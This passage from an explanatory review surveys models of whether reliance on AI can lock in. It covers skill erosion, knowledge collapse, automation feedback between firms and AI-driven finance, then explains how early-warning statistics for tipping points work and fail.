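On the two-year ramp, nearly two thirds of the gap comes from delay and would disappear if the change were slow enough, while the rest is hysteresis. Someone who watched AI prices fall and rise again over a few years would therefore see a much larger loop than hysteresis alone produces, and could easily overestimate how far conditions have to go back to reverse the reliance.

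The delay, unlike the fold, occurs because change has to grow from a small minority, and the smaller the minority, the longer this takes. When Lambiotte cut random switching to 0.5%, the two-year ramp ended before the population changed state. A long quiet period after AI becomes worthwhile, or stops being worthwhile, therefore doesn't mean that no change will come. He also found that a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave a population stuck with AI if the advantage lasts long enough.

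### Same averages, opposite outcomes

In Lambiotte's model, the number of people who use AI and the population's average skill together don't determine where the population ends up. Surveys of AI use usually report only the first, and would be better if they also reported the second.

Two hypothetical populations of 1,000 people, both at b = 0.6, each have 700 AI users and 600 experts. Everyone else has no skill, so adoption is 70% and average skill is 0.6 in both. In the first population, all 300 non-users are experts, along with 300 of the AI users. In the second, only 90 of the non-users are experts, along with 510 of the AI users. By the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to his simulations, the first population goes back to unaided work and the second ends with everyone using AI.

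With these starting conditions, a unit of skill in a non-user had about three times the influence of the same unit in an AI user. This is because people copy what they can see, and skill shows in the earnings of non-users but not in those of AI users. An AI user's skill also decays until they stop using AI. It still has some influence, because a user who stops keeps whatever skill is left.

Lambiotte tested how well average skill predicts the outcome across 8,820 simulated runs at this level of adoption. It predicted correctly in 86% of runs, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 71%. Equations that tracked the average skill of users and non-users separately, along with how widely skill varied among non-users, were right in 97%. A profession that wanted to know whether it could still reverse its reliance on AI would have to test the unaided skill of the people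 who use AI least, separately from everyone else's.

### Knowledge that nobody is paid to add

In Lambiotte's model, people lose only their own skill. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), examines what happens to knowledge that people share. It distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone in a field, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns a single case. In medicine, general knowledge includes how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge includes a particular patient's symptoms. Good decisions need both, and in the model, context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

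A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. Learning about the patient benefits the doctor, but the added knowledge mostly helps others later. This effect on others is called a learning externality, because the doctor has no reason to take it into account. AI advice about the patient replaces the learning that motivated the doctor, who then tries less hard. The doctor still makes good decisions but adds less to what the profession knows.

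Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision of the community's shared estimate. From one generation to the next, it follows

X(t+1) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X(t) + λ_G · I · e)]

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ_G is how much a unit of effort adds to shared knowledge, and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. People choose their effort so that a little more of it would cost exactly as much as it brings in:

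Δ · G(X) · λ_I · g(σ⁻² + λ_I · e + τ) = e^(α−1)

On the left, G(X) is the probability that the shared estimate is close enough to be useful. g is how much a little more precision about one's own case improves the odds of getting it right, and it falls as precision rises. That precision comes from what people know from the start (σ⁻²), what they learn by effort (λ_I · e), and the accuracy of AI advice (τ). Δ is the extra value of getting both estimates right. On the right, α sets how steeply the burden of effort rises. More general knowledge therefore encourages effort, and more accurate AI advice discourages it.

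The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), measures how strongly people react. It is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, and its critical value is 4. When the stock of knowledge X is close to zero, its usefulness G(X) shrinks like the square root of X, so effort shrinks like X raised to half the elasticity. The effort needed to keep a small stock from shrinking is proportional to X². If the elasticity is above 4, effort falls faster than the effort needed, and the remaining knowledge disappears. If it is below 4, any stock above zero recovers to a single high level. More accurate AI advice still lowers that level, but it doesn't trap society in a state without knowledge.

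When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on accuracy. The table shows solutions to the two equations for an elasticity of 5, σ⁻² = 0.5 and I = 2,000, with the remaining constants set to 1. The values are illustrative, and X can't exceed 1.

| Accuracy of AI advice, τ | Stock in the high-knowledge state | Stock below which knowledge collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
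| 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Above about 0.17 | No such state | Collapses from any level |

As the advice improves, the high state and the unstable threshold move closer together, meet at a knowledge stock of about 0.24, and disappear. This is a fold bifurcation like the one in the cubic model. Well over half of the knowledge is lost gradually before the fold, and the rest is then lost over the following generations even if the AI gets no better.

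Collapse is stable in this model even without AI, which resembles the permanent loss in the lake with the strongest recycling. But the third column shows how far the stock must fall before recovery fails. In this example, withdrawing AI advice completely would restore the old state as long as the stock hadn't fallen below 0.01, a loss of about 99%. Returning only to the moderately accurate advice of τ = 0.15 would fail at any stock below 0.10. Recovery thus depends on how long people wait as well as how far they reduce the accuracy of the advice. Acemoglu and colleagues used this result to propose a cap on the accuracy of AI advice.

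### Starting again from almost nothing

In October 2026, a month before Lambiotte's paper, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, described a model so similar that each paper is partly a check on the other. They worked independently. Their version adds a cost of crowding, because AI-assisted work becomes more alike and therefore less valuable as more people use AI, and a floor η below which a user's skill can't fall. Two stable states can exist only if

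(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

where c is the strength of crowding, m is the rate of random switching, and expert work earns 1. The left side is the feedback from lost skill minus the brake from crowding.

The term 1 + ρ has a large effect. With c = 0.25 and no skill floor, a calculation that treated everyone as having the average skill gave two stable states for b between 0.33 and 0.92. When Frigerio and colleagues let individuals keep their own skills, the range shrank to 0.79–0.96 with ρ at about 1, and vanished with ρ at about 2.8. They estimate ρ as 0.69 times the period over which people's choices persist, divided by the half-life of an unpractised skill, which they take to be weeks to months. With a half-life of three months, choices that persist for about a year would be enough to remove the hysteresis.

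Stubborn habits make it easier to return to working without AI. People who keep working without it for a long time stay skilled, and everyone else sees from their earnings that it can be done. But this also divides the population into people who are highly skilled and people who have almost no skill left.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reached a much darker conclusion in March 2026. Their equation for human capability H is

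dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and α and β are the speeds of learning and forgetting. In Lambiotte's model, learning is fastest for someone with no skill. Here, learning is nearly proportional to the capability that remains, and someone starting from zero has only ε, set to 0.01, to build on. In simulations, capability stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's own capability was below 0.80 on a scale where expert humans score about 1. It fell to 0.59 when the AI reached 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. Park and colleagues call 0.85 a critical threshold, and by their reading of benchmark scores, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

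Park and colleagues located the threshold at the steepest point of a simulated curve. In their averaged equations, the state in which people keep their full capability remains stable until AI fully matches experts, but random variation pushes simulated people out of it earlier. This is closer to noise-induced tipping than to a fold. They say that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not yet the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

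Their claim that a society would need centuries of practice to recover from a decade of delegation is harder to accept. If delegation stops completely, capability in their equation rises from 0 to one half in about 4.6/α, compared with 0.7/α for learning of Lambiotte's kind. Recovery from nothing is therefore six or seven times slower, which is a serious difference, but it would take centuries only if learning were extremely slow to begin with. When they lowered ε from 0.25 to 0.01, the recovery time rose from 28 to 78 of the model's time units.

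*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability to explore and solve unfamiliar problems. Whether a loss of this ability is reversible depends on an exponent γ, which sets how much rebuilding it depends on what is left of it. If γ is above 1, because weak teams also lack mentors and working routines, the model has a fold, and people may not regain the ability after AI use returns to its old level. If γ is below 1, recovery is smooth. Even with γ = 2 and the paper's other illustrative values, capacity would have to fall from a healthy level of about 0.95 to below about 0.05 before withdrawing AI failed to restore it.

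In these models, partly reducing reliance on AI often fails to reverse the loss of skills and knowledge. Ending that reliance completely usually works, unless almost all the skills and knowledge are gone, but it may be impossible in practice.

### Elastic effort and long careers

The condition on elasticity is the part of the knowledge-collapse model most open to challenge. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for effort makes people cut their effort by about a third. Nobody has shown that professionals react so strongly. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that Acemoglu and colleagues never estimated the elasticity. They add that professional norms, curiosity or rules can keep effort up when the private reward falls. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where compulsory years of training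 guarantee a minimum amount of learning.

The critique also points out that the mechanism could fail entirely if people spend the effort they save with AI on harder problems and add to shared knowledge there. Studies of AI at work have found productivity gains, but they measured workers' output, not whether the profession's shared knowledge grew. Kallel and El Louadi therefore treat how people use the freed effort as a central test of the model. Evidence that people share less in public, such as the decline of the programming forum Stack Overflow, doesn't settle the question either, because people may have moved the same reasoning to private channels.

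Another weakness of the knowledge-collapse model is that people live for only one period, generations do not overlap, and only the shared stock of knowledge passes to the next generation. Someone with a forty-year career has an additional reason to learn, because what they learn today will help with their own cases next year. Most members of a profession also trained under earlier conditions. Both facts should slow the decline, and the first might raise the accuracy at which the high state disappears, but neither removes the externality. Overlapping careers can also pass losses on to the next generation. In a model by the economist Enrique Ide, which Acemoglu and colleagues discuss, firms automate entry-level work and novices no longer learn from experts. Park and colleagues did include turnover, with newcomers entering at the population's average capability. Fixing newcomers' capability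 at 0.5 instead slowed the decline but did not reverse it.

In their baseline model, Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is hard to defend in fields where a machine can check its own results, such as formal proof or games. They acknowledge this in an extension that adds a constant flow of knowledge from synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. Knowledge then cannot collapse completely, and the trap becomes a state with low but positive knowledge.

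A small flow of synthetic data can keep the stock from falling to zero, but it does not prevent a severe loss. In the example from the table, people without AI contribute about 3.2 units of precision per generation. With AI advice at τ = 0.3, well past the fold, a synthetic flow of only 0.01 units keeps the stock at about 0.12, which is 85% below the original 0.80. A much larger flow, which AI companies hope for in science, could outweigh the lost human effort, but the model does not estimate how likely that is. The benefit also depends on which field receives the flow. Proofs that a machine can verify do little for bedside medicine, where checking a new idea takes years of work with patients.

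All of these models also treat AI as a replacement for expertise, at least in their basic form. If skilled people get more out of AI than unskilled people do, they have a reason to stay skilled. Lambiotte tested this by adding a share of the user's skill to the earnings from AI-assisted work. With moderate crowding and 2% random switching, the range of b with two stable states was 0.24 wide when skill added nothing, 0.14 when 20% of the user's skill counted, and 0.05 when 40% did. In Battu's model, more use of AI builds capacity instead of eroding it when the AI helps people explore, for instance by producing competing hypotheses for them to judge.

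This seems to me the most important objection in practice, because complementarity between AI and expertise varies from tool to tool, and developers can design for it. It may also fade as AI systems make fewer errors and expertise becomes less useful for catching them.

### Losses on record

The most direct evidence that experienced professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists who had begun to use AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. According to Park and colleagues, after 12 weeks of using AI, the 19 experienced doctors detected 21% fewer adenomas when working without it. The study was observational, so other changes over the same weeks, such as in the patients or the workload, could account for part of the decline.

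Much of the other evidence doesn't directly address the lasting loss of existing skills. Park and colleagues also describe an experiment in which high-school mathematics students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on unassisted exams than students without it. These students were learning the material for the first time, so they probably failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one. A version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers removed the deficit, which supports the point about design. Frigerio and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI assistance in reasoning and reading tasks could lower performance once the assistance was gone. Frigerio and colleagues add that such short experiments don't establish lasting losses.

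The evidence from older technologies covers longer periods but is less exact. Park and colleagues cite a three-year study in which people who used satellite navigation more had a greater decline in spatial memory, and simulator tests in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tasks of situational awareness. They treat the second figure as a 38% loss of capability, which is a stretch because a pilot who narrowly fails a test may have lost very little. Their largest dataset, school mathematics scores from 15 countries, provides little evidence about AI because it ends in 2022 and they treat internet adoption as the driver.

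Taken together, these studies make it fairly likely that heavy reliance on AI erodes some skills within weeks or months. This is less useful for judging reversibility, because in Lambiotte's model the return threshold depends on how fast people relearn skills, not on how fast they lose them. None of the models described here bases its relearning rate on people who stopped using AI. Park and colleagues write that the mathematics students who kept practising "recovered fully", but they report elsewhere that these students never fell behind, so the result isn't evidence of recovery.

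Memory researchers have long known that people often relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect called savings. If this also applies to professional skills, reliance on AI should be easier to reverse than in models where people learn and forget at the same speed. Lambiotte calls for measuring skill erosion and relearning separately, and Park and colleagues propose randomised trials that vary access to AI and track skill over time.

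As a smaller first step, a hospital could withdraw the AI from some of its endoscopists, chosen at random, and record their detection rates every month until the rates stopped improving. If doctors regained their skill over about two months and typically stayed off AI for six, ρ would be 3, and Lambiotte's approximate formula would put the return threshold at 0.75 instead of 0.29, removing most of the hysteresis. If regaining the skill took two years, the threshold would be 0.20.

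## Could automation or AI-driven finance shift abruptly between two states?

Reliance on AI can also reinforce itself through markets. A firm that replaces its staff takes customers away from other firms, and a fund that trades on an AI forecast moves the prices that other funds react to. In some economic models such feedback produces two stable states, while in others very similar feedback produces smooth change. The outcome depends largely on whether the feedback is strong compared with the differences among firms. Based on the available numbers, the feedback from automation does not appear strong compared with those differences.

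### The big push in reverse

Development economists use the "big push" model to explain why a country can stay poor even though modern factories could be profitable there. A shoe factory has high fixed costs and needs many customers, but its own workers buy only a few of its shoes, so it fails if it opens alone. If factories of many kinds open together, the workers at each buy what the others make, and all the factories make money. Each firm therefore industrialises only if it expects the others to.

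Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, turned this argument around. A firm that rents AI pays per use, so its costs shrink when customers disappear. A firm that keeps a full human team has to pay it regardless, which puts it in the position of the shoe factory. Its gain from keeping the team is

G = κM − dwℓ

where M is the size of the local market, wℓ is the payroll of a full team, and d is the share of the team that AI can replace. κ is the extra margin that a full team earns on each dollar of demand, for example because customers pay more for checked or customised work.

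With their central values, a firm with a payroll of $100,000 faces a market of $261,000 as long as all firms keep full teams. If κ is 0.15, the team earns an extra margin of $39,150. If d is 0.375, automating would save $37,500, so the firm keeps its team. If all the other firms automate, the market shrinks to about $238,000, because their former workers had spent 61% of their pay locally. The team's extra margin then drops to $35,700, which is less than the saving, so this firm automates too.

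Two self-fulfilling outcomes exist when G would be positive if every firm kept its team and negative if none did. In this example, that requires d to be between 0.359 and 0.392. If firms look only at current profits, they would all keep their teams as d rose slowly to 0.392, then switch to automation together. They would rebuild their teams only after d fell below 0.359. This is hysteresis, but the gap between the two thresholds is only about three percentage points. It is under one point in the paper's low-feedback scenario and about eight in its high-feedback scenario.

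Falling wages narrow it further. When firms automate, wages drop and human teams become cheaper, but workers also have less to spend. Each automating firm makes automation more attractive to the rest only if

κμ(w + Lw′) > dℓw′

where μ is the share of pay spent locally, L is local employment and w′ is how fast wages rise with employment. The left side is the effect on spending and the right side is the effect on the cost of a team. By Banerjee and Wang's formula, the two outcomes stop coexisting in the central case if a 10% fall in employment lowers wages by more than about 2.4%. Re-employment also matters. If displaced workers quickly replace half of their lost earnings in other local jobs, the gap roughly halves.

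Banerjee and Wang say that their exercise is "not a structural estimate". The ratio of revenue to payroll comes from the 2022 US Economic Census, and they infer local spending from studies of how many other jobs one new job supports. They chose κ with reference to typical markups, but nobody has measured it for this comparison. The mechanism requires κ to be positive. If automated services earned at least as much from each additional customer as services with full teams, the low-demand trap would disappear.

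### How shocks can pick one outcome

A model with two self-fulfilling outcomes doesn't by itself predict which one will happen. If firms look only at current profits, the outcome depends on where the economy starts. In the example, the economy returns to full teams if more than 52% of firms still have them, and otherwise automates completely.

This is less certain if firms look ahead. In Banerjee and Wang's model, each firm can reorganise only at random moments, so it has to guess what others will do before its next chance. Suppose firms get a chance every two years on average, discount the future at 5% a year and pay nothing to switch. If between 8% and 99% of firms start with full teams, widespread automation and widespread rebuilding are both self-fulfilling: either can happen if firms expect it. Switching costs shrink this range, and it disappears if automating a team and later rebuilding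 it cost more than about a third of a year's payroll in total.

Shocks can remove the indeterminacy. Suppose the profitability of human teams drifts at random, everyone can see it, and it sometimes falls so low that firms automate whatever the others do. Just above that level, a firm automates now because it knows that conditions may soon get worse and that other firms would then automate before it can reorganise again. Firms facing slightly better conditions anticipate this and also automate, and the same reasoning applies at successively higher levels of profitability. The reverse reasoning starts from conditions so good that every firm keeps its team and works downwards. Under certain technical conditions, the two lines of reasoning meet at a single boundary, and each firm's best choice then depends only on current conditions and on how many firms have already automated.

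If firms can reorganise very often, even the number that have already automated no longer affects the outcome. The economy settles in the state with the larger basin of attraction. In the example, that state changes from full teams to automation when d passes 0.374, although full teams could have sustained themselves up to 0.392. The shift is still abrupt, but it happens at the same value of d in both directions, so there is no hysteresis. If firms reorganise less often, the outcome still depends partly on history.

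A temporary subsidy can reverse automation only where the outcome depends on history. In the example, starting from complete automation, a subsidy of just under 2% of payroll would persuade firms to rebuild, and the government could end the subsidy once 52% of them had done so. To rule out a relapse caused by pessimism, the government would have to continue it until about 99% had rebuilt.

### Too much automation without a threshold

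The same loss of customers need not produce two states. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled firms that each choose what share of their tasks to automate. That share is

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

where s is the saving per task, N is the number of firms and k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. Here ℓ is the spending that the sector loses per automated task, not the size of a team.

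Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI costs 30, so s is 70. If workers spend half their income in the sector and replace 30% of their lost pay, each displaced worker costs the sector 35 in sales. With ten competing firms, the firm that replaced the worker bears only 3.5 of this loss. If k is 100, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, though 35% would maximise their joint profits.

This is a serious market failure, but it has no fold. If the cost of AI falls from 30 to 20, automation rises to 76.5%, and if the cost goes back up, automation returns to 66.5%. Layoffs by rivals reduce a firm's revenue by the same amount however much the firm itself automates, so they don't affect its choice. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a smaller market hurts firms with full teams more than automated ones, and this difference creates the second state. If further tasks didn't get harder to automate, firms in the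 layoff model would automate everything or nothing, but the jump would happen at the same cost in both directions.

The two models also have different policy implications. In the layoff trap, a temporary subsidy would have no lasting effect, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation. They suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would help displaced workers replace more of their lost pay and so reduce the need for the tax over time. Their parameter values are illustrative, so they can't show which model is closer to reality. Towns where a large employer closed for reasons unrelated to AI could provide evidence. If local service firms then automated more than similar firms elsewhere at the same wages, that would favour the reverse big push. If they lost sales but automated no more than the others, that would favour the layoff trap.

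### Firms that jump in an economy that doesn't

Individual firms may switch to AI abruptly even without feedback between them. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) assume that an organisation assigns each task to a human or to AI, whichever has the lower risk-adjusted cost. If a human costs 100 and AI costs 60, but the firm adds 45 for the extra risk of AI errors and legal trouble, the human keeps the task. If the added amount falls to 39, the firm gives the whole task to AI.

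The jump comes from the assumption that costs are proportional to the share of the task assigned. Banerjee and Singh note that other cost functions or constraints could make substitution gradual. They also call automation irreversible as long as human costs and constraints stay fixed and AI doesn't become more expensive again. If AI did become more expensive, the human would get the task back at the same threshold, so this isn't hysteresis either. The model describes what a cost-minimising organisation should do. If firms kept splitting a uniform task between people and AI for years, with no rule or capacity limit forcing them to, that would be evidence against the model as a description of real behaviour.

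Even if each firm switches to AI all at once, the economy may change smoothly because firms differ. Suppose the cost of human work ranges evenly from 60 to 140 across many firms, AI costs the same for all, and each firm automates when human work costs more than AI. As AI gets cheaper, firms switch one after another, and the share that have automated rises in a straight line. Now add feedback, so that a firm gains more from automating when others do. Let B be the extra gain if all the others automate. The extra gain is proportional to the share that do, so it is B/2 if half of them automate.

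| Strength of feedback, B | AI cost at which automation starts | AI cost at which it is complete | AI cost at which reversal starts | AI cost at which reversal is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 60 | 60 | 140 |
| 40 | 140 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 100 | 140 | 140 | 160 | 160 |

With B at 40, automation spreads twice as fast but remains fully reversible. Two states appear only when B exceeds the spread of costs among firms, which is 80 here. More generally, a jump requires that when 1% of firms switch, they lead more than another 1% to switch. A jump can therefore happen in part of an economy where many firms are close to indifferent about switching, even if the rest changes gradually.

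Banerjee and Wang derive the same kind of condition and acknowledge that differences among firms smooth the threshold. Judging by their numbers, the smoothing would probably be strong. In their central example, other firms' choices change a firm's gain from keeping a team by about 3.4% of payroll. If firms' costs of keeping a team are spread evenly over a wider range than that, the two states merge into one. The ratio of revenue to payroll that they report runs from 2.43 in accounting to 3.15 in advertising. With κ at 0.15, this difference alone changes the gain by about 11% of payroll, which is more than the 8% or 9% effect of other firms in the high-feedback scenario. Unless some other feedback adds to it, local spending is probably too weak to make a service economy with varied firms shift abruptly.

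### Tasks that hold out

Tasks differ, as firms do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. If AI mastered tasks in sudden waves, it would do nearly all tasks up to some length and fail nearly all longer ones. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70%, and the gains from newer models were similar for short and long tasks.

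This is good evidence that the driver, AI capability, changes smoothly, at least for text-based tasks up to late 2025. It is much weaker evidence that the economy will respond smoothly, because Mertens and colleagues measured what AI can do, not how many firms use it. They suggest that gradual progress gives policymakers time to adapt, but that holds only if adoption itself has no threshold.

Tasks that AI cannot yet do may also keep labour valuable. Suppose a report takes ten one-hour steps, and AI makes nine of them instant. A worker can then produce ten reports in the time that one used to take, but the remaining step is a bottleneck because it still takes an hour of human work. If customers want many more reports, demand for workers may rise. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes bottlenecks of this kind. In it, growing computing power automates tasks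 gradually, and expanding equipment quickly costs firms extra. Depending on the version, displaced workers either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force.

GATE can't be used to test whether the economy has two states, because in its baseline a benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions. A planner would never get stuck in an outcome that everyone could improve on by acting together, so the model rules out the failure that Banerjee and Wang describe. It also assumes a fixed set of tasks, although new ones might appear. Bottlenecks protect workers only until AI can do the last step. If there were no other work for them by then, wages could hold up for years and then drop suddenly. A long period of stable wages would therefore be weak evidence that the change will stay smooth.

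### Funds that follow the same forecasts

Feedback might be stronger in finance, where one firm's decisions affect others almost immediately through prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) combined three channels in one model.

The first is performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. If AI-driven selling pushes an asset's price below its underlying value, lenders may charge the issuing company more, which lowers that value. In the model, a fraction β of the gap between price and value carries over into the next period's value. With the estimated β of 0.28, a price 10% too low reduces the next period's value by 2.8%.

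The second channel is correlated signals. AI systems trained on similar data make similar errors, and ρ measures how much of the error they share. Shared errors don't cancel out across many investors the way independent ones largely do. The third channel is cognitive dependency, the weight that investors give to AI over their own judgement. The more they rely on AI, the faster their own judgement deteriorates.

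Each fund adopts AI if the advantage exceeds its own cost of switching, and the advantage grows with the share φ of funds that have already adopted. The equilibrium is

φ = G(ΔU(φ))

where ΔU is the advantage of AI and G is now the share of funds whose switching cost is below it. This is Granovetter's riot equation with switching costs in place of thresholds. The driver is career pressure, c, the penalty for a manager who departs from the consensus and does worse than others. At moderate pressure there can be two stable states, one with few adopters and one with many. When c reaches a critical value c\*, the low state disappears in a fold bifurcation and adoption jumps.

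According to Meng and Chen, funds abandon AI at a lower career pressure than c\* only if dependency has damaged human judgement. Without such damage, lowering the pressure to c\* would restore the old mix of strategies, because human analysts would be as good as before. If their judgement has worsened, pressure must fall further before funds leave AI. In Meng and Chen's equation, the variance of human errors grows by a factor of 1 + κd each period, where d here is dependency and κ is the rate at which skill fades. With κ at 0.02 and complete reliance on AI, the variance doubles every 35 periods. The gap between the two thresholds widens the longer and more heavily funds rely on AI.

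It makes sense that dependency widens the loop, but the "only if" is hard to reconcile with the fold. If two stable states exist at the same career pressure, a fund industry already in the high state should stay there when pressure falls slightly below c\*. The last row of the table above has separate thresholds for adoption and reversal even with no loss of skill. The claim would hold if something always selected a single equilibrium, as shocks do when firms can reorganise very often, but otherwise the loop already exists without dependency.

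The widening may also stop. In Meng and Chen's second version, investors forget a fixed fraction of what they know each period and learn from the cases they still examine themselves. If they rely on AI for half of their attention, their precision falls to half its original level and stays there.

Their evidence covers parts of the mechanism. Using quarterly filings by US investment managers, they found that the average similarity between portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. They estimate ρ at about 0.60 from the smaller differences in returns among AI-using funds. They estimate β from how long prices stay away from analysts' estimates of value, which they concede mixes self-fulfilling forecasts with ordinary learning. They take the rate of skill loss from research on memory, not on fund managers. None of this locates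 c\* or shows that the industry has two states. In their own simulation of 500 institutions, adoption rose along an S-curve from 10% to about 40% over roughly 20 years and never reached the state in which nearly everyone uses AI. The S-curve is not evidence of a fold, since ordinary technologies also spread this way without one.

They use these values of ρ and β and an estimated adoption share of about 70% to calculate that losses in extreme events are 18% to 54% larger with AI than without it. Another reason to doubt this figure is that part of the amplification in the model comes from orders moving prices less as AI spreads. They interpret this as a thinner market, but by their own definition it means a deeper one, which I expect would weaken the feedback.

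The theory makes testable predictions. If AI-using funds make the same errors in calm and turbulent markets, the differences among their returns shouldn't grow much in a crisis. In the filings, those differences grew by 8% for AI-using funds, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and by 41% for other funds, but the data include few crisis quarters. To study the loss of human judgement, Meng and Chen suggest looking at episodes when investors suddenly lose access to AI, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. If forecasters who had relied on AI for years regained their old accuracy within weeks, dependency could hardly keep the two thresholds far apart. The Italian ban came too early to test this, since few people had used ChatGPT for more than a few months.

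## How do early-warning signals work, and how often do they fail?

The models in the last two sections contain thresholds, but nobody knows where these lie in the real economy, or whether they exist there at all. Early-warning signals are statistics that might show that a threshold is approaching even when the system's equations are unknown. Most of them measure critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears certain thresholds, including fold bifurcations. Boulton, Buxton and colleagues (2023), who reviewed the methods for the Global Tipping Points assessment, describe it as a general phenomenon in many systems slowly driven towards a tipping point. The theory is solid, but slowing down is hard to detect in real data, and it doesn't always mean that a jump is coming.

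### Why recovery slows down

Suppose something knocks a system a small distance y away from its stable state. Close to that state, the pull back is proportional to the distance:

dy/dt = −ry

The disturbance then shrinks as y(t) = y(0) · e^(−rt), where r is the recovery rate. In the cubic model, r = 3x² − 1, where x is the stable state. The recovery rate falls from 2 at a = 0 to zero at the fold.

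In practice, new disturbances arrive before the old ones have died away. With random shocks of strength s, the equation becomes

dy = −ry dt + s dW

where dW is a random push whose variance over a short time dt is dt. In that time, the shocks add s²dt to the variance V of the fluctuations, and recovery removes 2rV dt. The two balance when

V = s²/(2r)

Now suppose someone observes the system at intervals of length Δ. By the next observation, a fraction e^(−rΔ) of the current deviation is left, and the rest of the new deviation comes from shocks that arrived in between. The correlation between each observation and the one before it is therefore

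lag-1 autocorrelation = e^(−rΔ)

As r falls, both statistics rise. The table shows the cubic model with one observation per unit of time.

| Driver a | Recovery rate r | Time for a disturbance to halve | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance compared with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

Close to a fold, r² falls linearly as the driver advances. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, tested forecasts that extend this line to zero. In the cubic model, a line through r² at a = 0 and a = 0.3 reaches zero at 0.367, slightly before the true fold at 0.385. A line through r at the same two points would put the fold at 0.52, long after the jump.

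According to Ashwin and colleagues, such a forecast works only if the driver changes much more slowly than the system recovers, the noise is small, and the estimate of stability is reliable. The trend must also continue until the threshold, and even a very good fit over a long period doesn't guarantee that it will.

### From a record to a warning

Analysts usually start by removing the trend from the record, because the formulas describe fluctuations around a state, not movement of the state itself. Removing too little or too much of the trend causes errors. Suppose a series consists of independent random errors with a variance of 1, so that its autocorrelation is zero. If the analyst overlooks a slope of 0.05 per observation, over 50 observations it adds about 0.52 to the variance and raises the autocorrelation to about a third. A trend that steepens over the years can therefore look like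 a loss of resilience.

The opposite error occurs in the cubic model from the table if we subtract from each observation the average of the five observations centred on it. The autocorrelation then rises from −0.24 to −0.02 instead of from 0.14 to 0.83, and the variance doubles instead of growing tenfold. The subtraction removes most of the slow fluctuations, which contained the signal.

The analyst then computes the statistics in a rolling window, for example on observations 1 to 100, then 2 to 101, and so on. Short windows give erratic estimates, while long ones average over the change the analyst wants to see. Suppose a rises steadily from 0 to 0.38 and the window covers half the record, a common choice. The variance in the last window is then only 2.3 times that in the first, because most of the tenfold increase happens near the end.

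The analyst then needs a measure of whether the statistic is rising. The usual one is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of values in time order:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / (all pairs)

For the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.67. A steady rise gives 1 and a steady fall gives −1.

A high τ is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring windows of 100 observations share 99 of them, so the statistic rises and falls in long swings even if the system is stable, and these swings can produce a large positive or negative τ. The standard significance tables for τ assume independent values, so they don't apply. Analysts therefore generate surrogate series, which are artificial records from a model with a constant recovery rate and constant noise, and put them through the same procedure. If 180 of 1,000 surrogates produce a τ at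 least as high as the real record's, the apparent warning could easily be chance. The surrogates should have the same average autocorrelation as the record. Surrogates made by shuffling the observations lose this autocorrelation and can make an ordinary record look exceptional.

Surrogates don't protect against an analyst who tries many settings and reports the best. Three ways of removing the trend, three window lengths and two statistics give 18 possible tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 60%. The tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Ashwin and colleagues warn that researchers who choose the variable, the filter and the alarm threshold after the event can find accurate signals of past tipping points that fail on future ones.

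### How long a record has to be

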